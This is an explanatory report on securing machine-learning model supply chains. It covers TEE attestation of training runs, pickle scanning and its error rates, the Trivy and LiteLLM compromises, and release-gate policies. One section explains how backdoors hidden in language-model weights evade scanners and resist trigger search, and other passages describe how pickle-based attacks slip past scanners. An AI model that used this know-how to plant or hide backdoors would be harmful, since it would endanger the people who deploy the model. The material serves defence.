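The training code normally arrives after the machine has booted, so the boot measurements don't cover it. The build agent therefore signs a statement that links the quote to the job's identifier. To connect a model with a genuine TEE, a customer has to follow the links from the quote to the job, from the job to its provenance, and from the provenance to the model's digest. If any link is missing, the quote proves only that a well-configured machine existed, not that it produced the model.

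### What hardware attestation can't show

A matching measurement means that the expected software loaded, not that it is harmless. If the image contains a training library with a backdoor, the quote will match every time, because the reference values include the backdoored library. SLSA excludes vulnerabilities in the image's software, physical attacks on the machine, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. This is a serious limit when the operator is under suspicion, because the operator has physical access to the hardware.

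The control plane must still be trusted too, because it checks the quotes and supplies the job's inputs. If it can log in to the environment remotely, an administrator could change the run after the check. The track allows platforms to let tenants send quotes to a verifier of their choice. A sceptical customer should insist on that option and ask for evidence that the image doesn't allow remote login.

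It's less clear how well Level 3 covers changes during a run. SLSA describes the level as evidence of continuous integrity until the environment shuts down, but a Level 4 under consideration would include hardware-attested integrity checks during a build. The TEE stops outsiders from changing the memory, but a malicious program with enough privileges inside the environment could still alter the training code after the measurement.

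SLSA's *Build Environment track* is still a draft, and its requirements could change significantly, according to SLSA's *Current activities*. A proposed rewording strongly recommends a TEE at Level 3 but would also accept a simpler security chip that measures the boot process. A supplier's claim to meet "Level 3" would then not show whether the training data was protected in memory. For now, a contract should specify the required technology and measurements as well as the level.

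### Why training is harder to attest than compiling

A large training run uses thousands of accelerators, such as GPUs, for weeks, whereas a compiler typically runs on one machine for a few minutes. At every step of training, the machines exchange the changes they have calculated, so a single compromised machine can influence the whole model. An attestation of the run would need a quote from each machine and evidence that the machines communicated only with each other. The draft track's section on distributed builds contains only the word "TODO".

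A TEE in the main processor protects the program that organises the training, but not the GPUs, which perform nearly all of the arithmetic. *Atlas* secures the transfer of data between the processor and the GPUs, but lists poor support for GPU attestation as a current obstacle. Some newer GPUs, starting with NVIDIA's H100, can run in a protected mode and sign statements about their own state, which would close part of this gap.

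Machines also fail during long runs, and the job resumes from its last checkpoint on replacements. An attestation quote from the first day provides no evidence about a machine that joined on the twelfth, so after each restart somebody has to attest the new machines as well as verify the checkpoint.

### Repeating the run instead

With ordinary software, a consumer can sometimes avoid all this by rebuilding the program and comparing digests. Under SLSA, this is one way to meet the requirements if at least two independent platforms get the same result. Independence matters because one attack can compromise both platforms if they run the same vulnerable build software. The owner of secret code would have to show it to an outside platform or maintain several platforms of its own.

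Training rarely gives the same result twice, because computers round numbers after each operation and the order of operations changes the rounding. In the common 32-bit format, for example:

```
(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
```

In the first line, the computer can't store 100,000,001 exactly and rounds it to 100,000,000, so the 1 disappears. GPUs add up thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on which part of the chip finishes first. The resulting rounding differences are usually tiny, but they grow because each training step starts from the result of the previous one. After thousands of steps, two runs of the same code on the same data end with different weights, and so completely different digests.

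Developers can force a fixed order. PyTorch, the most widely used training library, has a setting for this, but it often slows training and doesn't guarantee the same result on a different chip or with another version of the library. Quantization is much easier to reproduce. Once Liu and Tsai knew the settings, they could exactly reproduce most of the files they tried.

The alternative is to repeat short segments and accept small differences, as Choi and colleagues do in the protocol from the previous section. Differences have little time to grow between two checkpoints, but an auditor still has to set a threshold for harmless ones. A record of the chip type, driver, container image and package versions is most useful for setting that threshold. If the auditor can recreate the same environment, honest repetitions will differ less and the threshold can be lower, leaving less room to hide a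 change.

The number of segments also affects the chance of detection. If a publisher falsified one of K segments and the auditor repeats n of them at random, the chance of picking the false one is n/K. With 500 segments and 10 repetitions, that is 2 per cent. Other evidence, such as the memorisation test that Choi and colleagues use, could improve the odds by suggesting which segments to repeat.

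### Atlas: a TEE around the training pipeline

Researchers at Intel built *Atlas* for companies that rent their training infrastructure and don't fully trust the provider. The training runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. A helper program alongside the training job hashes every dataset and model that enters or leaves. It also records the settings, the changes to the weights and the state of the TEE. At the end of each stage, it signs all of this with a key generated in the TEE and sends it to a public log. The prototype uses an extended version of Sigstore's Rekor as the log.

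Each record includes the digests of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace the finished model back through fine-tuning and data preparation to the original dataset, as far as its policy requires. At every stage, it checks who signed the record, whether the files match their known good digests, and whether the TEE loaded the expected software.

The design treats the training provider, the model hub and the model's producer as possible attackers. It trusts the log's operator, the verifiers and the hardware, and assumes the hardware has no known vulnerabilities. In the prototype, however, the verification service is part of the helper program that collects the records, and this program runs on the provider's system. A customer who suspects the provider should run the verification elsewhere.

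The researchers tested the prototype by fine-tuning two models. One was BERT, an older and fairly small language model, and the other was a model that ranks search results, which they fine-tuned on Intel Xeon processors. Training took less than 8 per cent longer, and most of the extra time was spent generating the records. The researchers call these tests preliminary and don't report individual timings. Their result is consistent with earlier work by Chrapek and colleagues, cited in the paper, which measured an overhead below 10 per cent for models such as Llama 2 in Intel's TEEs. We can't infer much from either figure about a run on thousands of GPUs, and the paper leaves training across several machines to future work.

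### AIBoMGen: a platform that runs only approved code

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that works without a TEE. Users can upload a dataset, a model and some settings, but no scripts. The platform runs one of its own fixed training programs in a locked-down container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an AIBOM together with an in-toto attestation. The record also includes the container image, computing resource use and the results of a regular vulnerability scan of the image.

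This closes the loophole in SLSA Level 3. Users don't write the scripts, so they can't submit one that ignores the dataset and outputs a different model. The restriction also makes the platform less flexible, as it supports only classification and regression with TensorFlow on tables and images. A team that wants to try a new training method would have to ask the operator to approve and add it first.

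Customers have to trust the operator completely, including to protect the single key that signs everything. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. An agency would at least have less reason to lie about a model than the company that sells it.

The test ran on one computer with an RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card. Training for 5 epochs (passes through the training data) took 13.1 seconds and for 100 epochs 230.8 seconds, while generating the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds in both cases. The overhead therefore fell from 3 per cent of training time to less than 0.2 per cent. But these jobs were very small, and because the platform has to hash every file, generating the AIBOM would take longer with terabytes of data.

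The ban on uploaded code also leaves a gap, because a model file in Keras, TensorFlow's model format, can contain a layer that executes code when the platform loads it. The platform uses TensorFlow's safe loading mode and isolates the container, but Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough. Someone who broke out of the container could falsify the record. The platform would also accept poisoned data in a valid format.

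### Laminator and AICert

Atlas and AIBoMGen mainly record how a model was made. Laminator, a system by Duddu and colleagues, uses a TEE to sign statements about a model's properties and collects them in "property cards". According to Vandendriessche and colleagues, the cards can cover the model's training, its statistical properties and its behaviour when it answers. This could strengthen the evaluation summary, one of the release claims. If a benchmark runs in a TEE, the consumer can rely on the hardware and the program that calculated the score instead of trusting the evaluator.

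*Atlas* describes Laminator as complementary, and combining them seems sensible because a customer wants to know both where a model came from and how it performed. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that the cards use their own format, which other tools can't easily read, and that companies couldn't simply add the system to their production pipelines.

AICert, a tool from the company Mithril Security, relies on boot measurements by a security chip. It ties the training settings, the dataset digests and the final weights to a measured machine, but supports only fine-tuning in one predefined container. Like AIBoMGen, it makes its record trustworthy by limiting what the training team can run. Atlas accepts more kinds of pipelines, so a reviewer has to read more before relying on its record.

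### Controls a company can use now

None of these systems is ready to attest the training of a large model from start to finish. A company can still enforce a lot with ordinary tools, especially for fine-tuning jobs that it runs itself or orders from a supplier.

The gate accepts a model only if its provenance comes from a listed builder. Each builder's entry should name a specific workflow and signing identity, since "any job on this cloud service" would include jobs that an attacker started from their own account. This rule excludes a lot of current practice. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that Google Colab, AWS SageMaker and Kaggle Notebooks have no built-in provenance tracking, so teams that train there would have to move or add their own signing step. Their own signatures would be weaker evidence.

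**Pinned image digests.** Container images usually have a name and a tag, such as "alpine:3.17", and the owner can point the tag to a new image at any time. Build records in the format described in Docker's documentation include the digest of the image behind the tag, so it's possible to check later whether the tag has moved. It's safer for the job to request the image by digest and for the platform to reject any digest not on the approved list.

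**Lockfiles.** A lockfile with a digest for every package makes the installer stop if a registry delivers a different file under the same version number. It doesn't make the packages trustworthy, since it can also pin a malicious version. Ideally each package would have its own provenance, but SLSA's draft *Dependency Track* acknowledges that most open-source projects don't publish any. The draft therefore has companies record how each package entered their systems. At the first level they keep an inventory, at the second they bring in all packages through one controlled route, and at the third the platform blocks all other routes.

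SLSA Level 3 doesn't require builds to run without network access, because that would take substantial changes to both the platform and each individual build. Training code is especially hard to isolate because it often fetches a tokenizer or a base model when it starts and sends its logs to an outside service. The team has to copy these files to the job's storage beforehand and collect the logs locally. Machines that train together still need to reach each other, so the rule has to block traffic leaving the cluster rather than all traffic.

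The platform should also record the network setting in each run's signed provenance. SLSA warns against using the platform's configuration to infer that a build was safe, because access rules are hard to get right and tend to change. An auditor who finds the network blocked in October can't tell whether it was blocked during a training run in June.

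## What does a security scan result show?

Neither a lockfile nor a build record shows whether the files are harmless. Publishers and consumers also use scanners, which search files for signs of danger, usually without running them. A clean result shows that one scanner, with the rules it had at the time, recognised nothing dangerous in the files it could read. Customers usually take "passed security scanning" to mean more than that.

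### What scanners look for

| Target | How a typical scanner searches | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Packages with known vulnerabilities | Compares package names and versions with a database of published vulnerabilities | Unpublished vulnerabilities; packages missing from the inventory |
| Malware | Compares files with known malicious ones and looks for suspicious code | New malware |
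| Secrets | Searches for text that looks like a password or access key | Secrets in an unusual format |
| Model files that run code | Lists the functions that a file would call while loading | Harmful use of ordinary functions; harmful weights |

A vulnerability scanner cannot replace a malware scanner. A vulnerability is normally a developer's honest mistake, and it enters the scanner's database once somebody has found and reported it. A malicious package release has no entry at first, so a vulnerability scanner will not flag it.

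### Why refusing pickle works better than scanning it

A pickle file is a small program that Python runs to rebuild a saved object. Most of its instructions create ordinary things such as lists and numbers, but some can import functions from any installed Python package, call those functions or change existing objects. Many harmless models need these instructions to rebuild their layers, but an attacker can use the same ones to run commands on the consumer's machine. A safetensors file contains no such instructions.

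A pickle scanner has to judge whether the instructions in a file are harmless. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the common scanners rely mainly on the names of the functions a file imports. Fickling has a list of safe functions, ModelScan has a list of dangerous ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both. But the same function can be used in harmless files and in attacks. For example, some harmless image-recognition models use Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object and which an attacker could also use. Flagging every use of `getattr` therefore raises false alarms, but a scanner that ignores it may miss an attack.

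A rule against loading pickle files avoids the need for this judgement, because the loader never carries out a file's instructions, however well an attacker has disguised them.

A rule against pickle files is less disruptive than it used to be. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3 per cent), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Refusing pickle files would therefore affect at most those 929 repositories, and fewer if some also offer their weights in another format.

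Older models are more of a problem. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 21 per cent of the models it studied existed only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. If a company needs such a model, it can load the file once on an isolated machine without passwords or network access, save the weights as safetensors and sign the new file. The publisher's attestations won't cover the new file. Tan and colleagues also suggest repackaging a held model so it can pass their gate.

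The rule should list the accepted formats, because a list of banned ones will probably be incomplete. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists eight ways of saving a model that can let an attacker's code run when the model is loaded, including joblib, NumPy's format, HDF5 and ONNX. Experts don't fully agree on these eight, since Tan and colleagues include ONNX among the reference practices for storing models.

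File names aren't a reliable guide to format either. Qin and colleagues found 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle, but 580 of them did not need it. Pickle can also sit inside an archive such as a ZIP file. The gate should therefore check each file's contents, and the company should configure its loader to open only accepted formats. The loader setting also matters when a repository offers both formats, because publishers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model.

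### Safe loading and custom code

A company that can't avoid pickle can use a restricted loader, such as PyTorch's weights-only unpickler, which calls only approved functions. The company should switch it on explicitly in its own loading code, because defaults can change between library versions and any program can override them.

Restricted loaders also reject some harmless models. *PickleBall* proposes such a loader, and according to Qin and colleagues it failed to load 51 of the 252 harmless models in the paper's own evaluation. The failures included 36 of 51 models from YOLO, a popular family of models that find objects in images. Users have a reason to turn the protection off when a model fails to load, so the company should decide in advance who may grant an exception.

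A safetensors weights file can't run code, but a model repository can also contain Python scripts that define unusual layers, convert the weights or load the model. These scripts run with the same permissions as the program that calls them. If Example Labs releases its safetensors weights with a script for a new type of layer, that script can do anything the user's account is allowed to do. Tan and colleagues' embedded-code claim would at least disclose the script. A consumer can turn this claim into a requirement that the package contain no scripts, or only scripts whose digests match versions a reviewer has approved. The loader should block all other scripts, including any it would otherwise download while loading the model.

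An organisation can also load a suspicious model in a sandbox and watch whether it starts other programs or tries to connect to the internet. Tan and colleagues treat this as optional evidence because a robust sandbox takes a lot of engineering. A test that finds nothing is also weak evidence, because malicious code may run only after a certain date or on certain machines.

### A scan claim that a gate can use

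"Passed security scanning" doesn't identify the files, the scanner or the date. Here is an invented scan attestation for Example Labs that does:

```
subject:         legal-summary, all files in the signed manifest
                 root sha256 = 77d0...be19
predicate type:  scan result, version 1
scanner:         Example Scanner 4.2, sha256 = e3b1...70fa
settings:        default, sha256 = 15c9...d2a6
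rule database:   1 October 2026, 06:00 UTC
scope:           code that runs on loading; 4 of 4 files read
findings:        none
finished:        1 October 2026, 09:12 UTC
signed by:       security team, Example Labs
```

The subject's digest should match the files customers receive, because a clean scan of the source code doesn't cover anything an attacker adds to the finished package.

The scanner's name matters because different scanners can give very different results. Qin and colleagues ran three scanners on files that they considered harmless and that had no Hugging Face scan result. ModelScan flagged none of the files it could read, PickleScan flagged 22.8 per cent and Fickling flagged 99.4 per cent. A publisher who wanted a clean report could choose the most lenient tool. A scanner's settings can also change the result, so the attestation includes a digest of them.

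The rule database needs its own date because many scanners download new rules between versions. A scan run today with year-old rules can't recognise malware that first appeared last month.

The scope has to include what the scanner searched for and whether it read every file. In the same test, ModelScan could process only 69.5 per cent of the files. If a report counts the rest as clean, a customer will think somebody has checked them. A gate should treat an unread file as missing evidence.

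Findings need more detail than "pass" or "fail" because customers tolerate different risks. Of the 8,859 pickle files with a valid Hugging Face result in Qin and colleagues' sample, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A customer who accepts only "safe" files would hold back about a third of them, while one who also accepts "caution" would hold back almost none.

A gate can use the time and the signer to reject a result that is too old or comes from someone the customer has no reason to trust.

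### Accepting a signed result or scanning again

Consumers who have the model's files are usually better off scanning the model on arrival. They can pick the scanner, use the latest rules and check the exact bytes they received. They also don't have to trust the publisher, who has an interest in a clean result, or a hub's choice of scanner.

A signed result is more useful for things the consumer never receives, such as the packages installed on the training machines or a private code repository. It can also speed up a review. If the publisher's report explains why its model triggers a warning, the consumer's reviewer can check that explanation instead of investigating the warning from scratch.

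Running two scanners may help, but less than it would if their misses were independent. If each independently missed 5 per cent of malicious files, only 0.25 per cent would get past both. However, the scanners that Qin and colleagues compared check files in similar ways, so a file that gets past one is more likely to get past another. If the gate acts on an alarm from either scanner, there will also be more false alarms. The consumer gains more by combining tools that look for different things, such as a pickle scanner and a package scanner.

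### Most alarms can be false even with a good scanner

Suppose a company scans 100,000 artifacts, of which 100 are malicious. Its scanner catches 95 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. All of these numbers are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Passed | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
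| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are correct, or about 9 per cent, because there are so many more harmless files than malicious ones. In general:

```
share of alarms that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

p = share of artifacts that are malicious
d = share of malicious artifacts that the scanner flags
f = share of harmless artifacts that the scanner flags
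```

An alarm is therefore a reason to look more closely, not proof of an attack. A clean result lowers the chance that an artifact is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. But five malicious artifacts still passed the scan, and one may be enough to steal a company's passwords.

The false-alarm rate largely determines how much work the scanner creates. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alarm, 1,094 alarms take about 180 hours. A false-alarm rate of 25 per cent would produce about 25,000 alarms, which would take one person roughly two and a half years. Reviewers would probably start approving files without reading them long before they finished.

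### Measured error rates

A false-positive rate of 25 per cent is realistic for pickle files. In tests by Qin and colleagues on files from popular new repositories, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, or 25.1 per cent. The 706 were the files for which Hugging Face had no scan result and the 21 it had labelled "unsafe", its most serious warning, so they weren't a random sample. Qin and colleagues classed all 21 as harmless, though all three scanners flagged every one. The researchers didn't check in the same way whether any files labelled "safe" or "caution" were malicious.

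Attackers can also design files that a scanner misreads or can't open. In the study, all three scanners failed to process one group of such files.

Earlier researchers tried to reduce these errors by examining more than function names. MALHUG, a 2024 system, extracts the scripts in a repository, analyses what happens when a model file loads and then checks what the code means. Tan and colleagues plan to use its collection of malicious files.

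Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, follows the pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, and examines how the file uses each function. They tested it on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. It read every file, missed none of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones, averaged over three runs. This is a large improvement if it holds up, but the researchers built the benchmark themselves and included a type of attack they had discovered. Even if the 92 malicious models were a random sample of all attacks, the scanner could still miss about 3 per cent of attacks overall.

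The benchmark also makes DITTO's alarms look more reliable than they would be where malicious files are rarer. Almost 9 per cent of the models in the benchmark are malicious, so about 93 per cent of DITTO's alarms are correct. If only 100 of 100,000 files were malicious, the same error rates would produce about 800 alarms, of which only one in eight would be correct. A company comparing scanners should therefore ask for the two error rates separately and apply them to its own estimate of how many malicious files it receives.

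### Trivy, a scanner that became malware

Trivy is a widely used open-source vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to replace parts of it with malware that collected passwords and access keys. Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not fully contained an earlier breach.

Many companies run Trivy automatically through a component called trivy-action and select the component's version by a tag, such as "0.34.0". As with container images, the owner can move a tag to different contents. According to GitHub's advisory *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags to malicious code on 19 March. A company that had used the same version number for months could suddenly have received malware. The tags pointed to the malicious code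 for about 12 hours. A malicious release of Trivy itself was available for about 3 hours, and two malicious container images were available for about 10 hours from 22 March.

Nobody can move a digest in this way. Companies that selected Trivy's container images by digest were safe, as were most that selected trivy-action by commit hash. The exceptions had pinned a version from before 9 April 2025. That version was harmless, but it fetched a second component by tag, and the attackers had moved that component's tags too. Pinning therefore protects a company only if the pinned component also pins everything it downloads. The one trivy-action tag that the attackers did not move had a GitHub feature that prevents changes to a published release.

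Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* reports that the compromised scanner's results looked normal while the malware collected data. The results may have been correct. A customer who checked only the findings, date and version number would have had no reason to reject them, but a digest of the scanner would have revealed the change. A scan claim should include that digest, and a gate should treat any result from a compromised copy as missing until somebody repeats the scan.

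### How the attack reached LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a popular Python package that connects applications to language models from many companies. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind it, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that their release process used the Trivy scanner without a fixed version. The scanner ran in an environment that held the credentials for publishing releases, and Dholakia and Jaff believe the attackers obtained the credentials this way. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI.

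The company found no malicious code in the main branch of its repository, so scanning the source there would not have revealed the problem. Its scanner had made the company less secure because it could reach credentials that it didn't need for reading files and writing a report. Dholakia and Jaff now plan to run tests, scans and publishing in separate environments, and to replace permanent credentials with short-lived ones.

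Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available:

- LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes until PyPI quarantined them, which stopped further downloads.
- PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads.
- Willison (2026) passes on an analysis of PyPI's download data by Daniel Hnyk, who counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes.
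- Kaspersky gives about five hours, which matches the time until the packages' final deletion at 16:00 UTC.

PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because the registry received the reports and carried out the quarantine. It is also broken down into 1 hour and 19 minutes until the first report and another 1 hour and 12 minutes until the quarantine. Nobody seems to have explained why LiteLLM's figure differs. A company checking whether it was affected should search the whole period from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, as LiteLLM advises, since a few extra hours take little effort to check.

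Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it used fixed package versions. But Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88 per cent of them set no version limit that would have excluded the malicious releases.

The timing also shows why a clean scan of a brand-new release is weak evidence that it is safe. For more than an hour after the upload, nobody had reported the malware to PyPI, so a scanner that relied on known threats could easily have passed it. PyPI recommends a cooldown, a rule that makes the installer ignore releases less than, for example, three days old. This would have kept out both malicious versions, but it would also delay urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to let those through.

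Afterwards, LiteLLM published a list of earlier releases it had checked. For each release, the list gives the digest, the matching commit in the code repository and the results of two checks. One looked for known traces of this attack, and the other compared the package with the source code. This is much better than "passed scanning", because a customer can match the digest and repeat the comparison. But the list doesn't name the tool or its version, and a search for traces of one attack won't find a different attack.

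On 21 October 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM again. LiteLLM (2026) writes that this time the company's own release process "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that it stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. Build records for the container image gave the source repository as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". A person could easily overlook the extra hyphen, but a gate that compared the record with the expected repository would have rejected the image.

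### Backdoors in the weights

A model can be stored in safetensors format, contain no scripts and pass every scanner but still have a backdoor in its weights. Scanners look for dangerous code, and a trained backdoor contains none. It consists of small differences spread across weights that look like any others. A static scanner also never runs the model, so it can't detect how the model behaves when the backdoor's trigger appears in its input.

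Running the model can reveal a backdoor only if somebody tries the trigger or something close to it. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens, the units that a model processes, from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities. Testing all of them at 1,000 per second would take almost 4,000 years, and the tester would still have to recognise the harmful behaviour, which might be only a subtle flaw inserted into computer code.

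Researchers are therefore looking for ways to detect backdoors without guessing the trigger. Tan and colleagues cite one detector for language models, CLIBE, but their design doesn't rely on such tools. They plan to use backdoored models to test whether the gate holds back a model with a poorly documented origin, not whether it finds the backdoor.

Liu and Tsai's statistical tests missed small edits to a quantized model even though the researchers could compare it with an honest copy, which a consumer who downloads an unfamiliar model usually doesn't have. Other detectors may do better, especially on cruder backdoors, but detecting backdoors that researchers implanted doesn't show that a detector would find one an attacker designed to evade it.

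A gate can still use a detector's result if the claim is narrow enough. A machine can check the claim "Detector D, version 3, reported nothing for this digest", but that claim should be graded "sampled" and can't support the claim that the model has no backdoor. For sensitive uses, a company should also require a known publisher and a documented training history, and restrict the model's permissions. Even with restricted permissions, a backdoored model can still give harmful answers.

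## How does a release gate reach a decision?

A signature, a build record and a scan report each provide evidence for a few conditions, so a release gate has to combine the results into one decision about the whole model. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that can allow an artifact, block it, or quarantine it, which means keeping it out of trusted systems until somebody reviews it. They want the same gate to guard training, fine-tuning and deployment.

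### Four steps and a record

The gate works in this order:

1. It checks that the claims follow the expected layout and that the files are in accepted formats, and it enforces safe loading.
2. It verifies Sigstore signatures and in-toto provenance attestations, if the release includes any.
3. It scans the packages and any files that could run code while loading.
4. For high-risk artifacts, it can also use reports from tools that watch a program as it runs. These tools notice if the program tries to connect to the internet, starts other programs or writes unexpected files.

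The first three steps don't run the artifact, so malicious code in it has little chance to run unless it exploits a flaw in a scanner.

Tan and colleagues don't assume that publishers sign their work, so the gate verifies signatures only "if the release includes any". Without trustworthy provenance, the gate relies on safe loading and scanning, and quarantines the artifact if the evidence is insufficient. Tan and colleagues don't define how much evidence is sufficient, so each organisation has to define this in its policy.

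The gate writes a machine-readable record of every decision, including decisions to admit a model. After an incident like the Trivy attack, a company could search these records for every model it had admitted because of a compromised scanner's report. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* proposes that the record also contain the policy's digest and any exceptions granted. The digest matters because a model may have passed in March under weaker rules than today's.

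### An unsigned checkpoint from a hub

Tan and colleagues illustrate the gate with a team that wants to fine-tune a checkpoint from a public hub. The release has no named signer, and its format allows code to run during loading. The gate applies its format rules, scans the files and extracts any embedded scripts for inspection. It then quarantines the checkpoint and records which claims are missing, what the scanners found and how to fix the problem. For example, the team could convert the weights to an accepted format or obtain a signature and provenance from the publisher. If the organisation has a sandbox, it can also load the checkpoint there, and the gate blocks the checkpoint if it starts unexpected programs or tries to connect to the internet.

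The paper doesn't explain why the forbidden format in the example leads to quarantine instead of a block. Quarantine makes sense for the missing signature, which is missing evidence, but the forbidden format is a failed condition. A policy has to specify for each condition whether failure leads to quarantine or a block. The difference is small as long as nobody can load a quarantined file, but the team will want to know whether to repair this release or look for another model.

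### A worked policy

Suppose Example Labs has fine-tuned a model to answer customers' questions, and a retailer wants to use it. The retailer's gate applies this invented policy:

```
policy:      support models, version 3
protects:    production servers

   condition                                        if failed    if missing
1  all weights are in safetensors                   block        block
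2  the package contains no scripts                  block        block
3  Example Labs' release team signed the manifest   block        block
4  every file matches the manifest                  block        block
5  the base model's digest is approved              block        quarantine
6  every dataset's digest is approved               block        quarantine
7  an accepted scanner found nothing serious        block        quarantine
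8  the scan is at most 30 days old                  quarantine   quarantine
9  the model needs no network access                quarantine   quarantine

decision:    the most severe result above; if there is none, allow
exceptions:  one digest, a named owner, at most 30 days
```

The gate blocks an unsigned release from Example Labs because the company signs all its releases, so a missing signature is suspicious. If a publisher has never signed anything, the retailer might choose to quarantine its releases instead.

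The release arrives on 7 October 2026 with a signed manifest and an attestation about its training. The gate gets these results:

| Condition | What the gate finds | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Two safetensors files, no scripts | Pass | None needed |
| 3 and 4 | A valid signature from the expected signer, and every file matches | Pass | None needed |
| 5 | The attestation lists an approved base model by digest | Pass | None needed |
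| 6 | The dataset "product-manuals" has an approved digest, but "support-chats" has only a name | Missing: quarantine | Example Labs supplies the digest from its training records |
| 7 | A clean report from an accepted scanner | Pass | None needed |
| 8 | The scan finished on 28 August, 40 days ago | Fail: quarantine | The retailer scans the files again |
| 9 | The release requests internet access to look up orders | Fail: quarantine | The retailer refuses it, or permits only its own order system |

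The gate quarantines the model even though six of the nine conditions passed, because a valid signature can't make up for an unidentified dataset.

The old scan is the easiest problem to fix. The gate could start a new scan automatically before involving a reviewer. Whoever runs the customer service system must decide whether to allow the network request. If they do, they should add only the order system's address to the policy so that condition 9 can pass.

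The dataset problem is harder to fix. If the training job recorded a digest for the support chats, Example Labs can sign a more complete attestation. If it didn't, hashing the chats now wouldn't help, since somebody may have changed them after training. Example Labs would then have to retrain the model, or the retailer would have to grant an exception.

Once the problems are fixed, the gate should check all nine conditions again, because Example Labs may have changed other files while preparing the new release.

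### Policy engines and admission controllers

Companies can build such a gate with an existing policy engine, a program that compares data with written rules and returns a decision. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose engine with its own rule language, Rego. Other programs send OPA data and act on its decision, so developers don't have to build the rules into each program. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (2026) found that OPA, Cloud Custodian, Kyverno and Pulumi were the most popular tools of this kind in open-source projects.

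Many companies run their models with Kubernetes, which manages containers on a cluster of machines and starts them in small groups called pods. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* explains that admission control takes place whenever somebody asks the cluster to create, change or delete something. An admission controller intercepts the request and can have a policy engine check it first. If the check includes the container image's signature, the controller can refuse the pod before the cluster downloads the image (Kubernetes, 2023). *Implementation of New Security Features in CMSWEB Kubernetes Cluster at CERN* (2024) describes how the physics laboratory CERN uses the policy engine OPA in this way, through an add-on called Gatekeeper.

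Sharma's *Supply Chain Security with GitHub Artifact Attestations and Kyverno* gives a short policy for Kyverno, a policy engine built for Kubernetes. The policy requires every image from one company's section of GitHub's registry to have provenance signed by a specific workflow on the main branch of a specific repository. Otherwise, the cluster refuses the pod. Sharma argues for such rules because teams produce and store attestations but rarely enforce them, so someone with a stolen password can still push an image by hand and run it.

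The policy has two gaps that a company copying it should close. It covers only images from that one address, so a second rule has to refuse images from anywhere else. It also verifies who signed the provenance but doesn't compare the inputs listed there with expected values, so it wouldn't detect an unapproved dataset.

A bigger problem for models is that a rule about container images often checks the software that runs the model, but not the model itself. The weights are often too large to put in the image, so the pod reads them from separate storage. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an add-on that inserts a small container, which runs first and verifies the model's signature. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start.

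The add-on was still alpha software when Sigstore announced it, and it checks a pod only if the pod has a certain label at creation. A pod created without the label, by mistake or on purpose, avoids the check. A Kyverno rule could refuse pods that use the model storage but lack the label. The conference talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (DevConf.CZ, 2026) combines the two tools in a similar way, using Kyverno to block workloads that refer to unsigned models.

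### Joining several attestations

A release gate must check that attestations match each other, as well as checking each one separately. Otherwise, an attacker could present a valid code review for one commit with a valid build record for another. Both signatures would be genuine, but nobody would have reviewed the code that went into the product.

An in-toto policy prevents this by describing how the steps fit together. A guest post for SLSA demonstrates a policy for a software package with source, build and release steps. For each step, the policy lists the keys that may sign, the expected inputs and outputs, and tests on the attestation's content. The build's input has to match the commit from the source step, and the released file has to match the build's output. For Example Labs, the steps could be code review, training and upload. The policy has an expiry date, after which every check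 fails until somebody renews the policy.

The demonstration also shows how easily a policy can omit an important rule. The source step relies on an earlier check of the repository. The published rules test which tool ran that check, but not whether the repository passed, so an attestation from the right tool would seem to satisfy the policy even if it reported a failure. Before relying on a policy, a company should try it on releases that ought to fail.

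### Letting later stages rely on one check

Evaluating a long policy takes time, and the stage that runs a model may not have access to all the evidence. The gate can therefore sign a summary of its decision. SLSA's *Verification summary* specifies the format. The summary contains the artifact's digest, the verifier, the time, the policy and the result, and can also list the digests of the attestations the verifier used.

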